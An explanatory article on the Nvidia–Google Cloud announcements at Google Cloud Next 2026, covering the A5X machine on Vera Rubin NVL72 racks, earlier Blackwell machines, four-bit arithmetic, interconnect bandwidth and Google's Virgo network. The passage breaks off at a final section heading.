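# The Nvidia and Google Cloud announcements at Google Cloud Next 2026

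## Nvidia chips in Google's cloud before April 2026

On April 22, 2026, at the Google Cloud Next conference in Las Vegas, Nvidia and Google Cloud announced four additions to the AI services they sell together. Nvidia designs GPUs, chips that do many calculations in parallel and are the most common hardware for AI. Google Cloud is Google's computing rental business. The first addition was A5X, a rentable machine built on Nvidia's upcoming Vera Rubin NVL72 racks. The second was a way to run Google's Gemini models on Nvidia chips in customers' own data centers. The third was a set of virtual machines that combine Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs with confidential computing, a hardware protection that hides data in use even from the machine's operator. The fourth added Nvidia's Nemotron models to Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, Google's service for choosing, customizing and running AI models and agents.

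Next is Google Cloud's annual product conference. The 2026 conference lasted three days. It drew more than 32,000 people and produced 260 product announcements, according to the trade site webhosting.today, so the Nvidia announcements were a small share of the total. Nvidia says it had already worked with Google Cloud for more than a decade, and by April 2026 Google offered four kinds of machine with Blackwell chips, the Nvidia generation before Vera Rubin.

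### What a cloud company rents out

A cloud company owns data centers and rents out time on the computers in them. A customer chooses a machine type, starts a machine, and pays while it runs. Some customers pay the full rate for machines on demand. Others commit to a year or more for a discount, or take Spot machines, which cost less because Google can reclaim them at short notice. GPUs are scarce enough that Google added two more options, which its product managers Mehta and Kim (2025) described in *Google Cloud at GTC*. One starts a job whenever enough chips become free, and the other reserves chips for fixed dates. The release notes for Compute Engine, Google Cloud's machine rental service, list maximums of seven days for a machine under the first option and 90 days for a reservation (*Compute Engine release notes*).

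Cloud providers usually sell virtual machines, or VMs. A program called a hypervisor divides one physical computer into several VMs, each of which behaves like a separate computer with its own operating system, so the provider can sell one server to several customers. A bare-metal instance has no hypervisor. The customer's software has direct access to the server's processor and memory, and nobody else shares the machine. A5X is a bare-metal product. The confidential machines that Google previewed in April are VMs, meant for servers that run several customers' work at once.

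### Why one chip is not enough

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that a computer combines with the text it receives to predict what comes next. Training sets those numbers. For weeks or months, the computer runs enormous amounts of text through the model, measures how wrong each prediction was, and repeatedly makes slight adjustments to the parameters. Inference is using the finished model to produce answers, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A single answer takes a tiny fraction of the computation that training takes, but a popular service answers millions of people all day, so it can need about as many chips in total as training does.

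The largest models need more than one GPU for both jobs. Google's Lohmeyer (2025) noted in *Expanding our NVIDIA partnership* that models have grown from billions of parameters to trillions. In a compact format that uses four bits, or half a byte, per parameter, a trillion parameters fill 500 gigabytes. Each GPU in Google's G4 machines has 96 gigabytes of memory, so six could just hold the model, with little room left for the working data of the conversations it is serving.

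So engineers split the model across GPUs. In tensor parallelism, a common method, each GPU holds a slice of every layer and does its part of that layer's multiplication. The GPUs then add their partial results together and share the sum, an exchange called an all-reduce, and none of them can start on the next layer until the sum arrives. In training, groups of GPUs that process different batches of text also have to combine their corrections to the parameters. These expensive chips may sit idle while data is in transit.

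A change Google made to G4 shows how much the connection between GPUs affects performance. Google gave the GPUs in each machine a more direct path to each other. *The G4 VM is GA* (Kim and Vu, 2025) reports up to 168% more throughput and 41% less delay between tokens when a model runs split across the GPUs. These are the seller's best-case figures, but the gains are large given that the GPUs themselves did not change.

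Engineers distinguish the scale-up network, the very fast links among chips in one server or rack, from the scale-out network, the slower links that join servers or racks to one another. GPUs connected by NVLink, Nvidia's scale-up link, can exchange data after every layer of a model without too much delay. If a model needs more GPUs than one NVLink network holds, its engineers have to plan how to split it so that less data crosses the scale-out network. Much of the change in Google's Nvidia machines over time has been an increase in the number of GPUs that share an NVLink network.

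### AI Hypercomputer, and two kinds of chip

Google sells all of these machines under the name AI Hypercomputer, a brand for a package of AI chips, the networks and storage around them, the software that spreads work across them, and the various ways of paying. Google runs its own Gemini models on the same foundation, according to *What's next in Google AI infrastructure* (Vahdat and Lohmeyer, 2026), the post in which Google presented A5X. According to Google Cloud's *AI Hypercomputer release notes*, Google widened its AI Hypercomputer documentation in August 2026 to cover every GPU machine it rents, including types several generations old, so the label alone indicates little about what a machine can do.

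The package includes both Nvidia chips and Google's competing Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), which Google designs, uses itself and rents out. At Next, Google presented a new generation of TPUs in the same post as A5X. Vahdat and Lohmeyer said Google offers both kinds of chip because "one size doesn't fit all" and customers have different workloads and requirements.

Software is probably the most concrete of those differences. A great deal of AI code depends on CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and companies can move that code to a newer Nvidia GPU with little rewriting. Mehta and Kim advertised A4 as an easy step up from older GPUs in Google's cloud. Moving to TPUs can take more work. In April 2026, Google's native TPU support for PyTorch, one of the most widely used tools for building models, was still in preview with selected customers. Some work, such as 3D rendering or simulating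 a factory floor, also needs a chip that can process graphics. Customers who build on Nvidia's chips also keep the option of leaving Google, because they can rent the chips elsewhere. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle had all announced in May 2024 that they would deploy Nvidia's GB200 chips, DatacenterDynamics reported.

### From eight GPUs to a rack

Google introduced its Blackwell machines over 2025. Its earlier A3 series used the previous Nvidia generation, the H100 and H200.

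| Google's name | Nvidia hardware | GPUs on one NVLink network | Launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| A4 | HGX B200 server | 8 | Preview in early 2025; general availability March 17, 2025 |
| A4X | GB200 NVL72 rack | 72 | Preview in early 2025; general availability September 10, 2025 |
| G4 | RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell | None; up to 8 GPUs share a slower link | Preview August 11, 2025; general availability October 20, 2025 |
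| A4X Max | GB300 NVL72 rack | 72 | Preview October 28, 2025 |

Like its predecessors, A4 was a server with eight GPUs that a customer rents whole. It had 2.25 times the peak computing power and fast memory of the earlier A3 High machines, according to InfoQ's *Google Cloud Launches A4 VMs with NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs for AI Workloads* (2025). At general availability, Google offered it only in Council Bluffs, Iowa. In December 2025, Google Cloud warned that a firmware fault in the B200 could interrupt work and recommended that customers reset their A4 GPUs at least once every 60 days.

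Google Cloud's chief executive, Thomas Kurian, said when he announced A4 that Google was the first cloud provider to bring the B200 to customers. Mehta and Kim made a narrower claim about the rack-sized system, writing that Google was the first "hyperscaler", meaning one of the few very large cloud companies, to make it available. DatacenterDynamics noted that CoreWeave, a smaller company that specializes in AI, had also brought GB200 racks to its cloud by the time A4X entered preview. Microsoft had said in October 2024 that it was the first cloud to run GB200 servers of any kind. In 2026 Google would make the weaker promise to be "among the first" with Vera Rubin.

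A4X was the larger change. It is built from liquid-cooled racks, in each of which NVLink joins 72 Blackwell GPUs and 36 of Nvidia's Grace processors. Customers still rent it in VMs with four GPUs each, so 18 VMs make up a rack. By Mehta and Kim's figures, an A4 machine performs 72 petaflops in 8-bit arithmetic and an A4X rack performs 720 (a petaflop is a million billion calculations a second). Most of the difference comes from the number of GPUs, since each one performs 9 petaflops in A4 and 10 in A4X. A model can spread over as many as 72 GPUs on A4X before it has to send part of its traffic over the data center network, compared with eight on A4.

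This helps most with very large models, long documents and many simultaneous users, the uses for which Google marketed the machine. Google published a speed of 860,000 tokens a second for a full rack running Llama 2 70B, an open model that Meta released in 2023. With 70 billion parameters at one byte each, that model takes about 70 gigabytes, which fits on a single modern GPU. A rack can run dozens of separate copies of it, so the published speed is weak evidence of how much the 72-way connection helps.

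The Grace processors in these racks use the Arm design, a first for Google's GPU machines, so customers needed versions of their programs built for Arm instead of the more common x86. It also became important to place VMs that constantly exchange data in the same rack, and Google's scheduling tools had to take into account which VMs shared one. In a large job, one chip that slows down without failing can hold up all the others. Google calls such chips stragglers, and during 2025 it added tools to find them.

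The hardware was also harder to deliver. DatacenterDynamics wrote that Nvidia had reportedly redesigned the 72-GPU racks after finding overheating problems. There had been earlier reports that an unrelated design flaw would delay Blackwell. Google first showed its GB200 racks in October 2024. A4 then went from preview to general availability within weeks, but A4X did not become generally available until September 2025, almost six months after Google had described general availability as "coming soon". The A4X rollout is the nearest precedent for A5X, which also uses a new Nvidia rack.

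A4X Max kept the 72-GPU layout but used Blackwell Ultra GPUs, an improved version of the chip in A4X. Lohmeyer said each system had 1.5 times the 4-bit computing speed and memory of A4X, and twice the network bandwidth. Google rents A4X Max only as bare metal, so it had already removed the hypervisor from its top Nvidia machine before A5X. According to Nvidia, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab were using A4X Max by April 2026.

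G4 was meant for smaller jobs. Its GPU, the RTX PRO 6000, handles graphics as well as AI, and Google marketed the machine for simulation, video work, virtual desktops and models that fit on one server. Customers could at first rent one, two, four or eight GPUs. In March 2026 Google previewed fractions of a GPU, which rely on Nvidia software that divides a physical GPU into virtual ones. Lohmeyer (2026), in *Google Cloud and NVIDIA expand AI innovation across industries at GTC 2026*, suggested half a GPU for running language models, a quarter for video conversion or mid-range design work, and an eighth for remote desktops. The fractions became generally available on April 22, the day of the Next announcements, though at first in only one location, according to *G4 Fractional VMs are now available on Google Cloud!* by Google's Strzelczyk. Google's Blackwell range then extended from an eighth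 of a GPU to clusters of tens of thousands of GPUs.

### Preview and general availability

The launch dates above refer to either preview or general availability. Google cut its launch stages from four to these two in *And then there were two* (2020). A product in preview is ready for customers to test, but it may lack features and comes with no commitment to technical support and no service-level agreement, the contract term that promises a certain reliability. Unless Google states otherwise, customers should use it only in test environments. Previews last about six months on average, according to Google Cloud. A generally available product is open to all customers, ready for production use and covered by a service-level agreement where one applies, though customers may still find no free capacity.

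In an October 2025 post, Google described A4X Max as "now shipping in production" but ended by inviting readers to contact a sales representative about the preview. Both statements could be true if Google was already running the machines for some customers without offering everyone the usual guarantees. But someone who read only the headline would have thought the product was further along than it was.

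The four parts of the April 2026 announcement were at different stages of release. Gemini on Nvidia hardware in customers' own data centers was in preview, and so were the confidential G4 machines. Nvidia described one Nemotron model, Nemotron 3 Super, as available on Google's agent platform. A5X had not reached preview. Vahdat and Lohmeyer promised instances based on Vera Rubin when that platform became available "later this year".

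## The Vera Rubin NVL72 rack, unveiled January to March 2026

Nvidia launched the Vera Rubin platform in January 2026 at CES, the technology trade show in Las Vegas, more than three months before Google announced A5X. The chips had come back from the factory, but Nvidia was still starting up the first systems in its labs, according to ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Launches Next-Generation Rubin AI Compute Platform at CES 2026* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES* reported that the platform would reach customers in the second half of 2026.

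The platform's main product is Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack in which 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera CPUs (general-purpose processors) work as one machine. It keeps the basic layout of GB200 NVL72 and GB300 NVL72, the racks behind Google's A4X and A4X Max. Nvidia called it NVL144 until late December 2025, counting the two compute dies in each GPU package separately. *Vera Rubin*, a hardware analysis by Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026) for the research firm SemiAnalysis, notes that only the name changed.

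In March, around its GTC conference, Nvidia added a seventh chip to the original six: Groq 3 LPX, an inference accelerator that sits in its own racks. The NVL72 became one of five rack types that Nvidia sells as a set, alongside racks for Groq chips, CPUs, storage and network switches. The NVL72 handles core training and inference, according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*.

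### The parts and what they do

The Rubin GPU does most of the arithmetic. Each package contains eight stacks of HBM4, memory that sits beside the processor so that data can move quickly between the two. At launch, Nvidia listed 288 gigabytes (GB) of this memory per GPU, running at 22 terabytes a second (TB/s). It listed peak speeds of 50 petaflops for inference and 35 for training in NVFP4, its four-bit number format. In October 2026, Nvidia cut the memory speed to 19.2 TB/s.

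Memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed when a model generates text, because the GPU has to read parameters from memory again for every round of new tokens. A Rubin GPU could read its entire memory about 76 times a second at 22 TB/s, or about 67 times a second at 19.2 TB/s. A GB300 GPU has the same amount of memory and can read it about 28 times a second.

The Vera CPU runs the operating system, prepares data and schedules the GPUs' work. It has 88 Nvidia-designed cores and up to 1.5 TB of slower, cheaper memory. A direct link, NVLink-C2C, carries 1.8 TB/s between each Vera and its two Rubin GPUs. Kyle Aubrey, a director of technical marketing at Nvidia, writes that programs can treat the CPU and GPU memory as a single pool. Vera runs Arm software, so programs that customers adapted for the Grace processors in A4X should also run on it.

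Nvidia calls one Vera with its two GPUs a superchip. Each compute tray, a flat drawer that slides into the rack, holds two superchips, and the rack has 18 trays.

Nine more trays hold the NVLink 6 switches, four chips to a tray. At launch each GPU had 3.6 TB/s of NVLink bandwidth, or 260 TB/s across the rack. Nvidia has since lowered those figures to 3 TB/s and 216 TB/s. Any GPU can reach any other through a single switch. The switches also do part of the addition in each all-reduce. Aubrey says this can cut all-reduce traffic by up to half and improve the running time of tensor-parallel work by up to 20%, depending on the model and settings. NVLink can also encrypt the data it carries, which Nvidia needs to provide the confidential computing it promises across the whole rack.

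ConnectX-9 is the network card that links GPUs to other racks. Each card carries 800 gigabits a second, the same as the ConnectX-8 cards in GB300. Nvidia doubled the bandwidth to 1.6 terabits a second (Tb/s) per GPU by giving each GPU two cards.

BlueField-4 is a separate small computer in each compute tray, with a 64-core processor and its own network connection. It handles networking, storage and security for the company that operates the rack, and the customer's software can't access it. This is particularly useful on bare-metal machines, where the operator has no hypervisor to run its controls in. But Chu and colleagues expected most of the largest cloud companies to replace BlueField-4 with their own hardware or a plain ConnectX-9, which is cheaper. Google's racks could therefore differ from Nvidia's reference design in this component.

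Nvidia also changed how the trays are assembled. In GB200 and GB300 trays, workers had to fit delicate cables into a crowded chassis, and Chu and colleagues call those cables the major point of failure in assembly. The new compute trays have no internal cables. Their circuit boards plug into a central board instead. This design requires more expensive board materials because signals travel farther through the boards. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said at CES that the time to assemble a tray had fallen from two hours to five minutes.

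Liquid carries away all the heat from a compute tray, so the trays need no fans. In the Blackwell racks, air still removed about 15% of the heat. The liquid can enter the rack at 45 degrees Celsius, and outside air can cool water that warm, which saves the cost of refrigerating it. Nvidia kept that temperature from the Blackwell racks even though a Rubin GPU can draw up to 2,300 watts, compared with at most 1,400 for a Blackwell GPU.

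### One request to a mixture-of-experts model

Nvidia designed the rack with mixture-of-experts models in mind. Many layers of such a model contain a large number of separate blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small router that picks a few of them for each token. The model can therefore have a very large number of parameters but use only a small share of them on any one token. Aubrey gives a model with 10 trillion parameters as an example of where the industry is heading. At four bits each, those parameters fill 5 TB, far more than one GPU holds. Engineers could divide them over the 72 GPUs at about 70 GB each, leaving more than 200 GB per GPU for users' conversations.

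A request to this model enters a compute tray from the data center's general network through BlueField-4, or the cloud company's replacement for it. A Vera CPU typically splits the text into tokens, groups the request with others and passes the batch to a GPU over NVLink-C2C.

The GPU turns each token into a long list of numbers and starts on the first layer. One part of the layer, attention, relates each token to the ones before it. The GPU saves some of the results in its HBM4 memory, in a store called the KV cache, so that it does not have to recompute them for later tokens. The cache grows with the length of the conversation.

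The router then picks experts for each token, perhaps 8 out of 256. Most of them will be on other GPUs. The GPU sends the token's numbers over NVLink to those GPUs, which read the experts' parameters from their own memory, do the multiplication and send the results back. The first GPU then combines the results. If the model has 60 such layers, every round of tokens takes 120 exchanges. All 72 GPUs do this at once for different users, and the destinations change from token to token, so the traffic comes in unpredictable bursts. Having every GPU one switch away from every other helps the rack handle them.

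Rubin also removes a smaller delay at this stage. On Blackwell, a GPU moving from one expert to the next had to rewrite a short record in memory containing the parameters' location, then wait for the change to take effect. Rubin includes the location in the load instruction, according to SemiAnalysis' *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 inference*.

After the last layer, the model produces one new token, and the pass starts again for the next. The first pass processes the entire prompt at once, so arithmetic speed usually limits it. Each later pass adds only one token per user but still reads parameters and the KV cache, so memory bandwidth is usually the limit. If the cache outgrows the GPU's memory, software can move part of it over NVLink-C2C to Vera's memory, or to a storage rack farther away. Finished tokens return to the user through Vera and BlueField-4.

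So far the model's own traffic has stayed in the rack, and the request has not needed ConnectX-9. If some of the experts were in another rack, data for them would go from the GPU to Vera over NVLink-C2C, from Vera to a ConnectX-9 card over PCIe (the standard link for plugging cards into a computer), and then out over the scale-out network. GB300 had a shorter route because its GPUs connected directly to the network cards. Chu and colleagues explain that a Rubin GPU lacks the PCIe bandwidth for two ConnectX-9 cards, so Nvidia went back to routing data through the CPU, as in GB200.

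### Four-bit numbers and the 50-petaflop figure

NVFP4 stores each number in four bits: one for the sign, two for the exponent and one for the fraction. The format can represent only the eight magnitudes 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. To make such a coarse format usable, every block of 16 numbers shares an eight-bit scale factor, and a whole table of numbers shares a second scale factor.

If the largest number in a block is 0.030 and the scale factor is 0.005, the GPU stores that number as 6, since 6 × 0.005 = 0.030. Another number in the block, 0.018, divides to 3.6. The nearest available value is 4, so it comes back as 0.020, an error of 11%. Language models can tolerate many such small errors, but engineers usually keep the more sensitive calculations in larger formats. The block scale factors add half a bit per number, which increases the size of the 10-trillion-parameter model from 5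 TB to about 5.6 TB.

Smaller numbers take less time to read from memory, and a chip can fit more of the simple circuits that multiply them. Peak speed therefore depends heavily on the format, as Nvidia's specifications for a single Rubin GPU show:

| Format | Bits per number | Peak petaflops |
|---|---|---|
| NVFP4 inference, skipping zeros | 4 | 50 |
| NVFP4 training, counting every number | 4 | 35 |
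| FP8 | 8 | 17.5 |
| BF16 | 16 | 4 |
| FP32 | 32 | 0.13 |

The speed halves from NVFP4 training to FP8, in line with the doubling in bits, and falls by more than a factor of four from FP8 to BF16, a common training format. Nvidia had doubled the width of the multiplication circuits only for four-bit and eight-bit numbers. Chu and colleagues put Rubin's gain over GB200 at about 3.5 times in those formats and 1.6 times in 16-bit ones. Customers whose code runs in BF16 are unlikely to see anything close to the fivefold improvement that Nvidia advertised for inference.

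Another cause of the gap between 50 and 35 petaflops is that Rubin can skip zeros. Multiplying by zero adds nothing to a sum, so skipping those multiplications saves time. Earlier Nvidia GPUs could do this only if two of every four numbers were zero. Few programmers used the feature, because they had to force numbers to zero to fit that pattern, which made models less accurate. Rubin finds zeros already in the data and skips them. Its speed depends on how many it finds, and stays near 35 petaflops when there are few. Chu and colleagues expected more people to use the new method because it works automatically, but reported that many engineers doubted it would work well and that the 50-petaflop figure could turn out to be "purely marketing".

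Nvidia's fivefold claim compares Rubin's 50 petaflops when skipping zeros with GB200's 10 petaflops without skipping. When neither chip skips zeros, the gain is 3.5 times. The 720 petaflops of eight-bit (FP8) arithmetic that Google advertises for an A4X rack probably includes skipped zeros as well. If Rubin's 17.5 petaflops in FP8 is 3.5 times the GB200 figure, a GB200 GPU reaches 5 petaflops and a full rack reaches 360, half of what Google published.

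### Compared with the two Blackwell racks

The January column below uses Aubrey's network figure and the specifications reproduced in Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin achieves 40 million times more compute in 10 years*. The November column is from Nvidia's current product page. NVLink and CPU-link figures are totals for both directions.

| | GB200 NVL72 | GB300 NVL72 | Vera Rubin NVL72, January 2026 | Vera Rubin NVL72, November 2026 |
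|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-bit compute per rack, counting every number | 720 petaflops | 1,080 petaflops | 2,520 petaflops | 2,520 petaflops |
| Four-bit compute per rack, skipping zeros | 1,440 petaflops | 1,440 petaflops | 3,600 petaflops | 3,600 petaflops |
| GPU memory bandwidth per rack | 576 TB/s | 576 TB/s | 1,580 TB/s | 1,400 TB/s |
| NVLink bandwidth per rack | 130 TB/s | 130 TB/s | 260 TB/s | 216 TB/s |
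| Link between each CPU and its GPUs | 0.9 TB/s | 0.9 TB/s | 1.8 TB/s | 1.8 TB/s |
| Network to other racks, per GPU, each direction | 0.4 Tb/s | 0.8 Tb/s | 1.6 Tb/s | 1.8 Tb/s by Nvidia's count |

According to the November figures, a customer moving up from A4X Max would get about 2.3 times the dense compute, 2.4 times the memory bandwidth and 1.7 times the NVLink bandwidth. These gains are much smaller than the tenfold cut in cost per token that Nvidia also advertised, but that claim is about whole systems running a particular model.

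NVLink has improved less than compute, so jobs that exchange a lot of data speed up less. A job on GB200 might spend half its time computing and half exchanging data, never doing both at once. If each half speeds up in line with the table, the job finishes in about 45% of the original time, but exchanging data takes up two thirds of that time. Engineers try to avoid this by running computation and data exchange at the same time.

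Nvidia revised the specifications in late October 2026. In *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware*, Amir (2026) described the change as a quiet edit. Nvidia then told Wccftech that the earlier numbers had been preliminary targets and that the new ones are what the system sustains in volume production, according to TecStudio's *Nvidia quebra o silêncio sobre specs do Vera Rubin* (2026). Nvidia had marked the figures in at least one of its tables, a comparison of NVLink generations, as preliminary.

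Nvidia first advertised 13 TB/s of memory bandwidth for Rubin in March 2025. It later raised the target to 22 TB/s to catch up with a competing AMD chip, and asked memory makers for speeds well above the industry standard for HBM4. In February 2026 Chu and colleagues anticipated the cut, writing that the suppliers were struggling and that early shipments would probably run closer to 20 TB/s. In the final specification each memory data pin runs at 9.375 gigabits a second, down from about 10.75, according to ServerNews' *NVIDIA скорректировала характеристики GPU Rubin, снизив пропускную способность HBM4 и NVLink* (2026). The memory makers' difficulties do not explain why NVLink also became slower.

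Nvidia raised one figure in the same revision, the rack's total network bandwidth, from 28.8 to 32.4 TB/s, or 12.5%. Each compute tray has eight ConnectX-9 cards at 800 Gb/s, and adding the tray's BlueField-4, which has the same speed, would increase the total by exactly that percentage. Nvidia most likely began to count BlueField-4, in which case each GPU still has 1.6 Tb/s for reaching other racks.

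### Splitting a model inside the rack and across racks

Nvidia usually quotes NVLink in terabytes a second with both directions added together, and network cards in terabits a second for one direction. A reader who compares 3.6 with 1.6 would conclude that a GPU's connection inside the rack is little more than twice as fast as its connection to the outside. To compare them properly, halve the NVLink figure and divide the network figure by eight, since a byte is eight bits:

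- NVLink at launch: 3.6 TB/s ÷ 2 = 1.8 TB/s in each direction.
- Network: 1.6 Tb/s ÷ 8 = 0.2 TB/s in each direction.

The connection inside the rack was therefore nine times as fast. It is 7.5 times as fast at NVLink's current speed of 3 TB/s, or 1.5 TB/s each way.

If each GPU has to send 900 megabytes of token data to the experts in one layer, and all the experts are in the same rack, the transfer takes 0.6 milliseconds at the current NVLink speed. If the experts are spread evenly over two racks, about half the data, 450 megabytes, has to travel over the network between them, which takes 2.25 milliseconds, almost four times as long. In practice the difference could be larger, because the network path has more steps and other jobs may be using it.

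Engineers therefore try to keep the exchanges that happen in every layer, between experts or between slices of a layer, inside one rack. To use more racks, they commonly turn to pipeline parallelism or data parallelism. In pipeline parallelism, one rack runs the early layers and sends its results to another rack that runs the later ones, so data crosses the network once per pass. In data parallelism, each rack or group of racks has a complete copy of the model. Copies that only serve requests hardly need to communicate, but copies in training have to combine their corrections at every step.

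One Vera Rubin rack has 20.7 TB of GPU memory, enough to run the 10-trillion-parameter model. Training it takes far more, because for each parameter the GPUs also have to store corrections, running averages of past corrections and a more precise copy. A common training method needs about 16 bytes per parameter, or 160 TB for this model, which would fill nearly eight racks before counting other working data.

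Training such a model quickly takes many more racks than holding it in memory. Nvidia projected that training one on 100 trillion tokens in one month would take 16,000 Rubin GPUs, compared with 64,000 GPUs in GB200 racks. Aubrey attributes this fourfold reduction, which is slightly larger than the 3.5-fold gain in dense compute, to more efficient connections as well as faster chips. The 16,000 GPUs would fill more than 220 racks and would have to combine their corrections over the slower network at every step for a month.

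## April 2026: A5X and the network meant to join 960,000 GPUs

A5X is the machine type that Google announced on the Vera Rubin rack. Nvidia said in April that A5X clusters could grow to 80,000 Rubin GPUs at one site, or to 960,000 across several sites. Google's Vahdat and Lohmeyer gave the same numbers for Virgo Network, the company's new scale-out network for AI chips, which they described as "supporting up to 80,000 GPUs in a single data center".

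### What the two numbers promise

Both numbers are design limits on how many GPUs the network can connect. In April, neither company mentioned an order, a construction schedule or a date for reaching either number. Customers could not have installed any of the racks yet, because Nvidia did not expect to deliver them until the second half of the year.

Some of the wording could easily have led readers to take 960,000 GPUs for the size of a single machine. In its subtitle, Nvidia described companies building "AI factories" with A5X instances "scaling up to nearly 1 million Rubin GPUs". In *What’s new with the Cross-Cloud Network at Next ‘26*, Enns (2026) did not mention the sites and wrote only that Virgo on Vera Rubin NVL72 supported up to 960,000 GPUs.

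In October, Nvidia said that Google Cloud planned to expand its Vera Rubin infrastructure to as many as 960,000 GPUs over several sites, according to *英伟达：谷歌云计划将Vera Rubin基础设施扩展至96万块Rubin GPU* (2026), a brief from the Chinese business news service Yicai. *Google Cloud и NVIDIA запустят в ноябре инстансы на базе Vera Rubin* (2026), from the Russian trade site ServerNews, also called it a plan. *Google Cloud та NVIDIA оголосили про загальну доступність інфраструктури* (2026), from Ukraine's Компьютерное Обозрение, put the expansion "in the future". A plan is a stronger statement than a design limit, but none of these reports gives a date or mentions an order. The installed hardware is small by comparison. In July, DataCenterNews had reported that Google's first A5X instance was running, for one London startup.

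A Vera Rubin NVL72 rack holds 72 GPUs, so 80,000 GPUs fill about 1,111 racks. Twelve sites of that size would hold 960,000 GPUs in about 13,333 racks. Neither GPU total is a multiple of 72, so Google probably rounded. Twelve full sites is the simplest reading of the larger total, but Google has not said how many sites it means, and a larger number of smaller sites could also hold 960,000 GPUs.

One full site would have about 23 petabytes of GPU memory and a peak speed of 2,800 exaflops in four-bit training arithmetic (an exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second). Nvidia projected that training a 10-trillion-parameter model in a month would take 16,000 GPUs. A full site would have five times as many, so by that estimate a customer could train an extremely large model at a single site.

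### Three networks for three kinds of traffic

Training traffic is unusual because all the GPUs in a job finish a step at about the same time and then send data at once. *Introducing Virgo Network, Google's scale-out AI data center fabric* (Siman-Tov and Singh, 2026) includes a trace of one training job whose bursts lasted less than a millisecond and ran at the full speed of the links. Switches can store only a little waiting data, so a burst like this can overwhelm a network that has plenty of capacity on average. Since every GPU waits for the exchange to finish, one late transfer delays all of them.

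Google's answer was to split the data center's traffic over three separate networks. A GPU in an A5X rack would use all of them in the course of a training run:

1. It receives training text from storage over Jupiter, Google's established data center network. Google calls this "north-south" traffic.
2. It exchanges partial results with the other 71 GPUs in its rack over NVLink, the scale-up network, many times per step.
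3. At the end of the step it combines its corrections to the model with those of other racks over Virgo. This is "east-west" traffic, from one AI chip to another.
4. Every so often it saves a checkpoint, a copy of the training state, to storage over Jupiter.

Virgo uses remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets a network card write data straight into another machine's memory. This saves time on every transfer because that machine's processor doesn't have to copy the data.

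The separation means that a large read from storage can't slow the exchange of data between racks. Google can also replace one network without changing the other two, and it can design each Virgo generation around a particular chip. However, racks need extra equipment to connect to both Virgo and Jupiter, and spare capacity on one network can't carry the other's traffic.

Siman-Tov and Singh write that Google also uses Jupiter to link several sites for very large training runs. A 960,000-GPU cluster would therefore be a set of Virgo networks joined by another network. The two networks' roles overlap somewhat, because Koley and Singh (2026) say in *How we evolved Google's global and data center networks* that Virgo can also extend over more than one data center. They probably mean neighboring buildings, since Google describes Virgo's design philosophy as "campus as a computer".

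### Why Virgo has only two layers of switches

A switch takes in data on one port and sends it out on another. No switch has 80,000 ports, so engineers must connect many switches in layers. Each added layer lengthens the path and gives data another place to queue. Google was able to build Virgo with only two layers by using high-radix switches, which have many ports.

Google also calls Virgo non-blocking. In a non-blocking network, the GPUs can pair up in any way and every pair can exchange data at full speed simultaneously. This requirement determines how many GPUs two layers can serve. Suppose every switch has *k* ports:

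- Each switch in the lower layer connects *k*/2 of its ports to GPUs. The other *k*/2 lead to the upper layer, because data has to be able to leave the switch as fast as it arrives from the GPUs.
- Each of those upward links goes to a different switch in the upper layer, so there are *k*/2 upper switches.
- Each upper switch has *k* ports and uses one for each lower switch, so there can be at most *k* lower switches.

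With *k* lower switches serving *k*/2 GPUs each, the network can connect at most *k*²/2 GPUs. For 80,000 GPUs, *k* must be 400. The network would have 400 lower switches and 200 upper ones, and data would pass through at most three of them, going from the sender's lower switch to an upper switch to the receiver's lower switch. A third layer raises the maximum to *k*³/4 GPUs but lengthens the longest path to five switches.

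| Ports per switch | Most endpoints with two layers | Most endpoints with three layers |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 2,048 | 65,536 |
| 128 | 8,192 | 524,288 |
| 256 | 32,768 | 4.2 million |
| 400 | 80,000 | 16 million |
| 512 | 131,072 | 33.6 million |

This calculation only illustrates the principle, because Google did not publish the number of ports on its switches when it introduced Virgo. Its real layout probably departs from the formula. For instance, several chips might share a connection. Google says that one Virgo network can link 134,000 of its TPU 8t chips. By the same formula, that would take 518 ports per switch, just above the 512 that an engineer would expect from a chip designed in powers of two.

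Virgo also has several planes, each a complete two-layer network with its own control software. Every accelerator connects to more than one plane, partly to protect against faults. If a GPU's traffic were spread evenly over eight planes and one failed, the GPU would lose an eighth of its bandwidth but could keep working.

Planes can also let a network connect more GPUs, because engineers can divide a switch's capacity into a few fast ports or many slow ones. Each A5X GPU has 1.6 terabits a second for reaching other racks. A switch that can move 102.4 terabits a second could offer 64 ports at that speed, and two layers of such switches would connect 2,048 GPUs. If the same switch were divided into 512 ports of 0.2 terabits a second, two layers would connect 131,072 GPUs. Each GPU would then need eight connections, one to each of eight planes, to get its full 1.6 terabits. The network would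 need far more cables and switches in total, but it would still have only two layers. Google has not said how many planes Virgo has either.

### Slow and failed machines

Failures become routine at this scale. Suppose that each GPU, together with its share of the cables and other parts, breaks down once every five years on average. A job on 80,000 GPUs would have a failure about every 33 minutes, and one on 960,000 GPUs about every three minutes. A synchronized job stops when any part of it stops. If each failure wasted ten minutes, the 80,000-GPU job would lose about 30% of its time. Cutting that to two minutes would reduce the loss to about 6%.

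Google therefore put much of its effort into finding faults quickly. It already had tools to find stragglers, slow machines that can be hard to spot because every other machine in the job also appears slow while waiting for them. With Virgo, it added automatic detection of hangs, in which a machine stops responding, according to Siman-Tov and Singh.

According to Koley and Singh, the software finds and isolates the faulty machine, and the customer then restarts the job from its last checkpoint. Any work done since that checkpoint is lost. Google also measures the state of the network at intervals of less than a millisecond. Conventional monitoring takes a reading every 30 seconds, which averages out the short bursts that disrupt training.

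Neither post gives a failure rate or an average recovery time for TPUs or GPUs, so customers can't use the posts to calculate what share of its time a full-size A5X cluster would spend on useful work.

### Google's speed figures are for TPUs

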